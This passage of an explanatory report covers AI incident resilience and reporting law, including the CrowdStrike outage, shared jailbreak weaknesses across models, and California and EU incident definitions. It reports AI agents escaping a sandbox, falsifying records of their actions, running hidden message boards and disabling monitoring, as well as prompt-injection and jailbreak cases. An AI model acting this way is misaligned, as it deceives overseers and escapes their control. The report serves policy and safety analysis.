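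Neither an attacker nor an AI model caused the outage. CrowdStrike's Falcon product contains AI models, but the company says the faulty file was separate from them. The outage therefore falls outside the working definition of a major security incident, although it stopped essential services in many countries. It is still a useful comparison because it shows what one mistake can do when thousands of organisations run the same software.

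### One faulty file

Falcon monitors a computer for signs of an attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can block malicious software that starts early in the boot process. An error in the kernel can crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike regularly sends Falcon small files that describe new attack techniques.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a type of file the company introduced in February 2024. These files had 21 fields to compare against activity on the computer, but Falcon supplied only 20 values. Nobody noticed for almost five months because every file of this type had a wildcard in the last field, which matches anything, so Falcon didn't need to read a 21st value. One of the patterns sent on 19 July had a specific condition in that field. Falcon tried to read the missing value, read past the end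 of the list in the computer's memory, and crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike had several checks, and they all missed the mistake. Its automated tests used 12 cases, each with the same wildcard. The program that validated new files assumed that Falcon would supply 21 values. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says the company released the update partly because a stress test in March had gone well and earlier files of the same type had worked. Rehberger warns AI companies against this kind of reasoning. None of those earlier successes had involved the flaw, so more of them would not have shown whether it existed.

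CrowdStrike released new versions of Falcon itself in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Neither protection covered the small files, which were meant to reach customers quickly enough to stop new attacks. The company now releases these files in stages too, and lets customers decide when and where to install them.

### Why recovery took days

CrowdStrike sent out the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. The file did not affect computers that were switched off during that time, or any Macs or Linux machines.

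The withdrawal did not fix computers that had already crashed. Falcon loads early when Windows starts, so many machines crashed again before they could download a correction. Someone often had to start each machine in a special mode and delete the file by hand. If each repair took 15 minutes, 8 million repairs would take 2 million hours. By 29 July, ten days after the outage, about 99 percent of the usual number of Windows machines running Falcon were back online.

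### A hosted model can fail without stopping

A provider can centrally reverse a faulty update to a hosted model, so the resulting outage should end much sooner than CrowdStrike's did. This advantage is smaller for agents that run on users' own machines.

A quick repair also depends on somebody noticing the fault. People quickly notice when millions of computers crash, but a model that has become less accurate still answers on time and in the usual format. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, calls this silent degradation. It can happen because the provider has changed the model or because customers have started using it for different cases. In Shelby's example, a lender starts serving a new group of customers. Its model still scores every application promptly, but its decisions get steadily worse, and monitoring designed to detect outages does not detect the decline.

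Suppose a lender uses a model for 1,000 decisions a day and 1 percent are wrong. The provider then changes the model, and the error rate rises to 3 percent, which adds 20 wrong decisions a day. If staff recheck 50 decisions a day, they will find an average of three errors every two days, up from one. They might need a week to be confident that something had changed, and by then 140 more applicants would have received the wrong decision. These figures are invented, but a small rise in errors will nearly always take longer to detect than a crash.

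Shelby recommends regularly giving the model test cases with known answers and deciding beforehand how many errors should trigger a switch to a fallback. He acknowledges that this is harder when a company rents a model through an API, because the company cannot see inside the model and the version may change without notice.

### Do different models share the same weaknesses?

Two studies from autumn 2026 suggest that different companies' models share some weaknesses. If they didn't, a flaw would affect only part of the market.

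In October, *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) measured how many different attacks it takes to defeat every model in a group. The score is the smallest number of attacks that defeats them all, divided by the number of models. For eight models, it is 1/8 if a single attack defeats them all and 1 if every model needs its own. The attacks were jailbreaks that added text to a harmful request.

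The researchers studied distillation, which means training one model on another's output. They tested two groups of models before and after training them on output from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and again after further training on output from Claude Opus 4.6. The table gives the average number of attacks needed to defeat every model in a group.

| Group | Before | After DeepSeek-R1 output | After Claude output as well |
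|---|---|---|---|
| Six models, five of them from the Qwen family | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
| Eight models from five providers | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |

In a third group of ten small models, the models' individual resistance fell by 5.3 percent, while the number of attacks needed to defeat 85 percent of the group fell by 15 percent. This suggests that the extra training did more than make each model easier to attack. Testing the models one at a time would have missed most of the change. The true numbers of attacks needed may be lower than the published ones, because the researchers' search adds one attack at a time and does not always find the smallest set.

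These were open-weight models, so the researchers could examine their internal workings while preparing attacks. Outsiders cannot do that with GPT-6 Astra or Claude. Jailbreaks also differ from the indirect injections that threaten an office assistant. The result is most relevant to a company that keeps an open-weight model as a fallback. If Anthropic is right that several Chinese labs have trained their models on Claude's output, some of those models may have picked up Claude's weaknesses as well as its abilities.

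*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, September 2026) examined errors of judgement rather than attacks. The researchers gave seven models the same 64 trading decisions, in which a good trader buys when an asset's price is below its true value and sells when it is above. They removed the part of each decision explained by the gap between price and value, then measured how closely the remaining parts matched between models. Pairs of more capable models matched more closely. Having the same provider made no statistically significant difference.

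The consequence follows from a standard formula. If each model's remaining behaviour has variance σ², and the average correlation between models is ρ, the variance of the average of N models is:

(1 − ρ)σ² / N + ρσ²

Adding models shrinks the first term towards zero but leaves the second unchanged. In the experiment, the variance was about 0.021 for one model, and the second term was about 0.010. By the formula, averaging eight models would reduce the variance to about 0.011, compared with 0.003 if the models had been independent.

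Seven models are a small sample, and the 21 pairs overlap because each model appears in six of them. The study is therefore stronger evidence that models from different companies can behave alike than that the choice of company never matters. Most of the models were small or mid-sized, so the trend might not continue among the most capable models.

Ross and colleagues also simulated a market in which AI agents traded a single asset alongside traders who bought and sold at random. With accurate information, the price followed the asset's true value more closely as AI agents replaced random traders. The researchers then gave every agent eight comments per round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25 to 30 percent too high. When all the traders were AI agents, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as when all the traders were random. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the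 right direction only 42 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent when the comments were neutral.

The comments also told the agents to trade on the lower value, so the experiment partly measured whether they would follow instructions, much as a prompt injection test does. Each simulated market used only one model, so the results don't show whether a mix of models would have done better. Real markets also have many assets and include traders who would profit from correcting such a mistake. But the simulation illustrates how agents that all read the same false information can fail together without any fault in the provider's service.

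### What a second provider can and cannot do

A second provider gives less protection against outages if it depends on the same cloud company as the first. If two services are each down 1 percent of the time for unrelated reasons, both will be down together only 0.01 percent of the time. If a tenth of each service's downtime comes from outages at a shared cloud company, both will be down together about 0.11 percent of the time, or 11 times as often. That is still much better than relying on either service alone, provided the working service has enough capacity for everyone who switches to it.

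A second model is less reliable at catching the first one's mistakes when both find the same cases hard. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) analyses a setup in which one model writes software and another checks it for flaws. If their failures are independent, the chance that a flaw gets through is the first model's error rate multiplied by the second's miss rate. When they tend to fail on the same cases, that chance rises by the covariance between their failures.

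For example, suppose the first model makes an error in 10 percent of its tasks and the checker misses 10 percent of errors in general. If they fail independently, 1 percent of tasks will contain an undetected error. But if the checker misses half of the first model's errors, the figure is 5 percent. Buying the checker from a different company may not prevent this, because companies train their models on much of the same public text and code.

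People who work separately also tend to make the same mistakes. Ghanem cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 programmers' separate versions of a program failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Kim and colleagues, whose work Ross and colleagues cite, compared more than 350 language models and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer about 60 percent of the time. On a question with four options, two models that chose wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time.

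Ghanem's claim that models which build, defend and attack software will fail together is still a hypothesis. He also thinks a different kind of check can restore much of the lost independence. A conventional program that checks whether a payment exceeds a limit does not learn from the same text as a language model, so the two are unlikely to fail on the same cases. But the program can only check what somebody has written a rule for.

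*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) reaches a related conclusion using a mathematical model. Nagaraj and Lee work for the US Federal Reserve but wrote the paper in a personal capacity. In their model, adding more agents does not reduce the risk from a shared foundation model, and monitoring cannot prevent harm that happens too quickly to reverse. They recommend limiting dependence on any single model before a failure occurs. Their numbers are illustrative, so the paper explains how a shared failure could persist but does not estimate how likely one is.

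Using several providers, as they recommend, protects well against a faulty release or a stolen credential at one provider, but much less against a false news report that all the providers' models treat as true. Their recommendation is therefore compatible with Ross and colleagues' finding that changing providers may not make decisions more independent.

### The withdrawal of Anthropic's two best models

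A US government order in June 2026 was an unplanned test of how much organisations depend on a particular model. Anthropic received the order on 12 June. It barred foreign nationals from using the company's two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

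The government was worried that attackers could bypass Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said it had seen evidence of only a narrow method of doing so, which revealed minor flaws that other public models could also find. It restored general access on 1 July, 19 days after the order. More than 100 US companies and federal agencies had regained access to Mythos the week before, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

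ServeTheHome's *Anthropic Halts Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* gives the clearest first-hand account of the effects. Its writer was making good progress on a software development project with Fable, but the project stopped when the model became unavailable. Older Claude models still worked but were much less accurate at the task. The writer concluded that companies need software that can redirect important work to another model, and asked what happens if only one model is good enough to do it.

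Cosmic, a software company, automatically redirected some of its customers' agents to Claude Opus 4.8. Cosmic's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* (2026) told those customers that their agents would stay on the older model unless somebody switched them back. The redirection kept the agents working, but a customer who missed the notice could get poorer results without knowing why.

Security teams lost a tool they were using to find and repair flaws. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that more than 100 executives, including some from Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked the government to lift the ban. They wrote in a letter that the ban had "taken the best models away from defenders". But many companies were still experimenting with Mythos, so the harm was mostly delayed work rather than failed services.

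The British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports his statement but does not mention any cancelled treatment or other service failure. In *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’* (Birchall, 2026), Marc Warner, chief executive of the British AI company Faculty, said that "almost nobody took seriously" the possibility that the US could cut off access, and that European companies had no alternative ready.

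The lack of serious damage is only weak evidence that organisations can manage without a frontier model. Anthropic had released both models that same week, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic blocks most advanced AI models after US bars foreign use* (2026), so few customers could have built essential services around them. Anthropic's other models all stayed available. A harder test would be the sudden loss of every model from one provider, after customers had relied on them for years and dismissed the staff who used to do the work.

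The episode also revealed a shared dependence that a list of suppliers might not show. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government asked OpenAI to restrict its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. A European company that used OpenAI as its alternative to Anthropic would have had two suppliers but still depended on decisions in Washington. A downloaded open-weight model would have kept running, but it would have been less capable and the company would have needed its own hardware.

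### The outages of November 2026

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, the bank JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration also led to the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) reports that the government and the companies had no evidence of a cyberattack or a common cause. Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage.

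Unrelated outages can cluster by chance, so five prominent ones in a week can look suspicious even without a common cause. If prominent outages occurred at random, at an average of two a week, there would be about a 94 percent chance of at least one week with five or more during a year. The timing alone is therefore poor evidence of a link. The calculation does not prove coincidence, because the average is invented and the real one may be lower.

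AI had an indirect role in at least one outage. Organisations had been hurrying to fix software flaws that AI models had found, and the US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to such fixes. The cause was therefore more like CrowdStrike's mistake than an attack by AI, since a change meant to improve security stopped a system from working.

### How financial regulators treat AI suppliers

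Regulators already have rules on how banks and insurers depend on outside suppliers, and they apply those rules to AI. British rules require a financial firm to identify its important services, decide how much disruption to each is tolerable, and show that it could stay within those limits in a severe but plausible crisis. Shelby points out that an AI system supporting such a service counts as one of the resources the firm must plan for.

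A separate British law, passed in 2023, lets the Treasury designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the financial system. The Bank of England and the two main financial regulators can then directly supervise the supplier's services to the sector. When Shelby wrote in July 2026, commentators expected large AI and cloud companies to be among those designated. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, has similar provisions. It treats AI used in financial services as information technology, so it is subject to rules on testing, incident reporting and oversight of critical suppliers.

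These rules cover whether a service can continue if a supplier fails, not whether a model is accurate or fair. Shelby describes a bank that replaces its fixed rules for spotting suspicious payments with an AI model. The model may pass every quality test, but if the bank has scrapped the old rules, it has no substitute when the model is unavailable. A bank with an AI customer-service assistant is safer as long as it keeps enough trained staff to answer the calls. If it cuts those staff because the assistant works well, it will have too few people to take over during an outage.

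The rules have a gap for AI because firms usually define tolerable disruption as a length of time. A model that gives wrong answers for a month without going offline might never exceed the limit. Shelby proposes that firms also set a limit on errors, but a firm can enforce that limit only if it has an independent way to recognise wrong answers.

A single firm also cannot see how much its competitors depend on the same supplier. Ten banks that use the same AI provider for payment checks might each have a sensible backup plan, without knowing that the other nine have chosen the same replacement. If the provider failed, all ten would switch to that replacement at once. Only a regulator that collected the plans could discover this beforehand.

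## What the law treats as a serious AI incident in California and the European Union

California and the European Union each have a law that defines which incidents AI developers must report. Both definitions depend mainly on harm that has already happened. Death and serious physical injury can count under either law, but the theft of data from hundreds of companies might not.

### California's critical safety incidents

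California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models whose training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. Their developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), alters them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
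- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade the control of its developer or user, or carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft "with no meaningful human oversight". A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. In July 2025 the bill still set the threshold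 at more than 100 deaths, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

A developer must report an incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million can face a penalty of up to $1 million for failing to report, which is less than 0.2 percent of its revenue. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

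Members of the public can also report incidents through a confidential portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Cal OES must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review reports from the public.

California's public records law does not apply to these reports. Cal OES must instead produce an anonymised annual summary, and the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* gives 1 January 2027 as the first due date. Until then, outsiders have no official count of the reports developers have filed. At a hearing in August 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

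### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts an AI system or general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based, as the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms. It counts an incident or malfunction of an AI system as serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

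- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Under the EU's AI Act, a single death is enough to make an incident serious, and harm to property has no minimum value. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that companies have criticised the definition because many of its terms are vague or undefined.

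The Act requires two groups of companies to report serious incidents. Article 55 covers providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which are presumed to include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. These providers must report to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary document that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed and Meta has not, sets specific deadlines for these reports. Article 73 covers providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, who must report to national authorities.

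| What happened | First report on a general-purpose model, under the Code | Report on a high-risk system, under Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days | No separate category |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days, or 2 days for a widespread infringement |

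The Article 55 duty has applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* reports that negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed in May 2026 to postpone parts of the Act, and SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* reports that the Council then approved the change. The main rules for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, on 2 August 2028. The postponed rules include the ones that decide which systems are high-risk, so hardly any provider can owe an Article 73 report on a high-risk system before then.

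The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains that reports under Article 73 are meant to give authorities early warning of harmful patterns. The definition of a serious incident fits that purpose only partly, because it requires that someone or something has already been harmed.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, resembles SB 53 but gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident instead of 15 days. SB 53 has inspired a similar framework in Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

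### EchoLeak, Drift and Hugging Face under these laws

The EchoLeak flaw and the Drift thefts became public before SB 53 took effect. The table shows how the rules in force in December 2026 would apply to all three events. It includes data-breach law, which covers any organisation that loses personal data, whether or not it uses AI.

| Event | Report under SB 53 | Report under the EU AI Act | Report under data-breach law |
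|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | None | Probably none | None, because no customer is known to have lost data |
| Salesloft Drift breach | None | Probably none | Due from many of the companies whose records the thieves copied |
| Hugging Face break-in | None, according to Cal OES | Arguably due from OpenAI within five days | Due from Hugging Face only if the agents reached personal data that the law protects |

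Neither AI law treats a flaw that has harmed nobody, such as EchoLeak, as a reportable incident, however serious it could have been.

The duty to report the Drift breach came from data-breach law, because no frontier model had malfunctioned. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company that controls personal data has 72 hours after learning of a breach to notify its regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. A supplier such as Salesloft must alert its customers without undue delay. The GDPR protects even a business contact's name and email address. California's breach law covers a narrower list, including social security numbers, medical information and passwords to online accounts, so the same stolen record could require a notice in the EU but not in California.

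The Hugging Face break-in is the hardest to classify. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said at the August hearing that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Nobody was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion, which rules out the first three kinds of critical safety incident.

The fourth kind, deception, does not require injury. The law excludes only evaluations designed to get a model to deceive its developer. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that this exclusion covers the sort of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI's test measured hacking, and some agents falsified records of their own actions, which the test had not asked for. A regulator could therefore argue that the exclusion didn't apply. It would still have to show that the agents used this deception to defeat OpenAI's controls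 or monitoring, and that the deception revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The second point is disputable because the agents were looking for information about a test.

Whether OpenAI had to report the incident under the European rules is also debatable. The Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches includes cyberattacks, and one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on the market. But most of the agents ran on an unreleased model, and the harm to Hugging Face may not have been serious enough to require a report. If a report was due, OpenAI would have had five days to file it from about 20 July, when it linked its agents to the break-in. The Act does not require the AI Office to publish reports, so outsiders may never learn whether OpenAI filed one.

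OpenAI disclosed its part publicly on 21 July, well within California's 15-day limit, so the case shows a gap in the law more than a failure of disclosure. KQED points out that nobody knows how often other companies' models have escaped during tests without the companies disclosing it. Mission Local cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May, an incident OpenAI had not disclosed and SB 53 did not cover.

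### What falls between the definitions

A very large theft of data can fall outside SB 53 even if a frontier model carries it out alone. If an agent stole records from 700 companies and each spent $1 million dealing with the consequences, the total would be $700 million, below the law's $1 billion threshold. At $1.5 million each, the total would be $1.05 billion, but the state would have to accept that spending on lawyers and new passwords is "damage to, or loss of, property". The law includes intangible property, so stolen trade secrets might count, though they are hard to value when the owner still has them.

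An attack can also fall outside the definition because people controlled it. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, Claude did most of the tactical work, but people approved the important steps. If that amounts to meaningful oversight, the campaign would not be the kind of cyberattack the law describes, however much it harmed the victims. The definition also excludes outages, unless they result from one of the three kinds of conduct the law lists. A faulty update that stopped a widely used model for a week could cost far more than $1 billion without being reportable.

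Under California's SB 53, developers must report the theft of a model's weights as a "critical safety incident" only if it leads to death, bodily injury or a catastrophe. If a thief copied a leading model's weights and sold them, and none of these followed, the theft would not trigger a report. In the part of the law that protects employees who raise concerns, the definition of the same term also includes weight theft that leads to property damage.

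Data-breach law covers much of what the AI laws leave out, but it treats a shared incident as many separate ones. Each of several hundred victims reports its own loss to its own regulator, and none has to establish whether the same AI product caused the others. Breach laws also protect personal data, so a company that loses only source code or product designs may not have to notify anyone.

A developer can report an incident only if it knows that its model was involved. Thomas McClellan of the security company Palo Alto Networks told the August hearing that he expected it to be very difficult to identify which attacks came from a frontier model, according to CalMatters' transcript. A victim sees the commands that reach its servers, as Hugging Face did, but not which model wrote them.

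### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in on 16 November 2026. He alleges that the company knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and deceived the public about their safety, according to the Associated Press report *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). He argues that this conduct is a public nuisance under state law because it could endanger critical infrastructure and the public. Those claims don't depend on SB 53's thresholds. He wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

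*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices. The complaint also cites OpenAI's October report that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and research it published a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

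OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit singles out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to OpenAI's detailed published reports, stronger safeguards and new framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions.

The incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google support the first part of that answer, but they don't show that the break-in was unforeseeable. OpenAI's own warnings are evidence that some kind of trouble was foreseeable. In June, staff traced an alert to a message board that the agents had set up, and the test continued. OpenAI can still argue that misuse of an internal service did not make an attack on another company foreseeable. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

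### Late notice to the Australian government

Australia's complaint is that OpenAI took too long to report an incident. On 18 June 2026, a research model entered a restricted portal for Medicare statistics. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, 84 days later, on 10 September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model reached individual patients' records.

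Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI had taken too long, ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reported on 24 September. Emails and text messages described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show that the government was slow too.

Neither SB 53 nor ordinary breach law would have resolved this dispute. The breach injured nobody, so California would not have required a report. Even when an incident is reportable, the developer has 15 days from discovering it to report it, so a company that takes two months to notice can still meet the deadline. Breach laws generally place the duty to notify on the organisation that holds the data. That works when the organisation detects the intrusion itself, but here the intruder's owner knew first and the data's owner depended on being told. A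 direct duty to warn the victim would fill this gap, even if the regulator did not need to know.

### Where to set the threshold

A Cal OES spokesperson defended the high reporting threshold, telling Mission Local that SB 53 does not aim to cover every security incident involving an AI company. If it did, important reports could get lost among trivial ones. Suppose developers had to report every forbidden action an agent attempted, and this produced 10,000 reports a month. An official who reviews 20 a day gets through about 400 a month, so the agency would need 25 people reviewing reports full-time. Vague wording adds to the volume, because a company that fears a penalty will report anything that might qualify.

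Critics of the high threshold reply that it hides events that would reveal a danger before anyone dies. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the Hugging Face break-in. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. The bill would have counted a model's unrequested behaviour as an incident if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Wiener has a stake in defending his bill, but its wording fits the break-in better than SB 53's. Newsom's office says the state designed SB 53 to be updated as threats change. Two members of Congress who opposed SB 1047, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, told Mission Local they did not regret opposing it, and Khanna said the federal government was better placed to regulate AI.

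A threshold between these positions looks practical. A law could require a report whenever an agent enters an outside organisation's system without permission, even if it does no damage. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) refers to "dozens" of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited flaws on outside platforms. Even several hundred such reports a year would not overwhelm a state agency. Volume is a much stronger objection to requiring a report of every blocked attempt or successful prompt injection.

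OpenAI now also supports a stricter law, and in August it asked for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes that neither the Hugging Face break-in nor the incidents at Anthropic and Meta had triggered the law. Without a legal duty, practice varies between companies. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) recorded formal incident response plans at OpenAI but found no information about a framework for reporting serious incidents at Google DeepMind.

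### Near misses in aviation

Aviation has a separate system for near misses. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake in the same place six weeks before. United had warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn other airlines.

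The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others report mistakes and hazards in confidence to the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes names before sharing the lessons. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, but this protection does not cover crimes or accidents. Airlines and pilots must still report accidents and certain serious incidents separately.

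*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the expert study on which the state based SB 53, recommended reporting of adverse events. *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*, by the law firm Farella Braun + Martel, compares the proposed registry of AI incidents to those in aviation and pharmaceuticals. Like aviation's system, SB 53 keeps reports confidential, but it covers a narrower range of incidents and does not protect companies that report from penalties. Without that protection, companies may disclose less if their reports can be used as evidence against them, as California has used OpenAI's publications in its lawsuit against the company.

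Parts of aviation's incident reporting system would be hard to copy for AI. It has hundreds of thousands of potential contributors, so a report without a name rarely identifies anyone. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a detailed account of an incident could reveal which one was responsible. Immunity is also easier to justify for a pilot who made a mistake than for a company that ignored warnings to save time. A law could shield companies that report promptly from fines while leaving victims free to sue.

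### Outside auditors

An auditor can find incidents that a developer has missed or would prefer not to report. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but does not require them to hire any. SB 1047 would have required annual audits.

The federal government relies on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026 AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so auditors who start on time may at first have no common standard to audit against. The value of the audits will also depend on how much access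 the auditors get. OpenAI limited the access of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in.

California has begun to regulate AI auditors. In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent organisations that assess the safety of AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. The governor's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) followed the same month, in response to the incidents with AI agents.

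A state report published on 18 November recommends going further, with compulsory independent testing, wider incident reporting and a power for the state to order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency. The testing would cover training and development as well as deployment, so it would apply to unreleased models like the one most of the agents at Hugging Face were running on.

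## How the cases compare and what a larger incident would look like

The table compares six cases from 2024 to 2026. EchoLeak and the Word attack were demonstrations by researchers, and the CrowdStrike outage involved no AI model.

| Case | Model's role | First failure | How far it spread | Time to detection | Who could stop it | Confirmed harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, 2025 | Route to private data | Copilot obeyed an attacker's email | No known victims, though the flaw was in the shared product | Researchers found it first | Microsoft | None |
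| Self-copying instructions in Word, 2026 | Route to company documents | Copilot obeyed hidden text in a source document | Test documents only | A researcher found it first | Microsoft | None reported |
| Salesloft Drift, 2025 | None: thieves used the product's access tokens | An intruder got into Salesloft's GitHub account | More than 700 organisations possibly affected | 12 days from the first theft, five months from the first intrusion | Salesloft and Salesforce, by cancelling the tokens | Stolen customer records |
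| Claude Code campaign, 2025 | Tool | Hackers got round Claude's training to refuse | About 30 targets | Not published | Anthropic, by banning accounts | A handful of intrusions |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Unprompted actor | Agents escaped their sandbox through a shared service | One company's systems and a few outside accounts | About two and a half days for Hugging Face, nine for OpenAI | OpenAI, by stopping the agents, and Hugging Face, by cutting off access | Access to five datasets, four code repositories and internal credentials |
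| CrowdStrike, 2024 | None | Automated checks passed a faulty file | More than 8 million computers | Under 78 minutes | CrowdStrike could withdraw the file, but owners had to repair their computers | Cancelled flights and hospital appointments, and billions of dollars in losses |

Of these six, only the Drift breach meets the working definition of a major security incident. It reached many companies through a supplier, as did the ShinyHunters thefts of 2026, which also meet the definition. Counting victims can overstate the damage, however. Most of the data stolen through Drift consisted of names, email addresses, phone numbers and job titles, according to ThaiCERT's *Data Leak in Salesloft Drift Traced to GitHub Breach*.

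### What the cases have in common

Excess permissions made several of the cases worse. Drift's tokens gave access to support cases that a website chat tool did not need. In OpenAI's research environment, many workloads shared one credential for the service that supplied software, according to OpenAI's technical report. Agents used that credential to set up their first message board without breaking into anything.

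Victims detected incidents quickly only when something visibly stopped working. Computers crashed within minutes of CrowdStrike's update, but a thief with a valid token looks like an ordinary program and leaves the original data in place. Victims are therefore likely to be slow to detect any incident that consists of copying data, however good their staff are.

Responsibility was also divided, so the people who saw a problem often couldn't stop it. Hugging Face could see the attack but didn't know who owned the agents, and OpenAI, which could stop them, didn't yet know where they had gone. In the Drift case, customers could see their own records but not the break-in at Salesloft.

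The cases differ most in how much a central fix could repair. Microsoft could stop EchoLeak for every customer by changing its own servers. Cancelling Drift's tokens stopped further thefts but didn't recover the stolen records, and withdrawing CrowdStrike's file didn't restart computers that had already crashed.

### Mass theft through an office assistant

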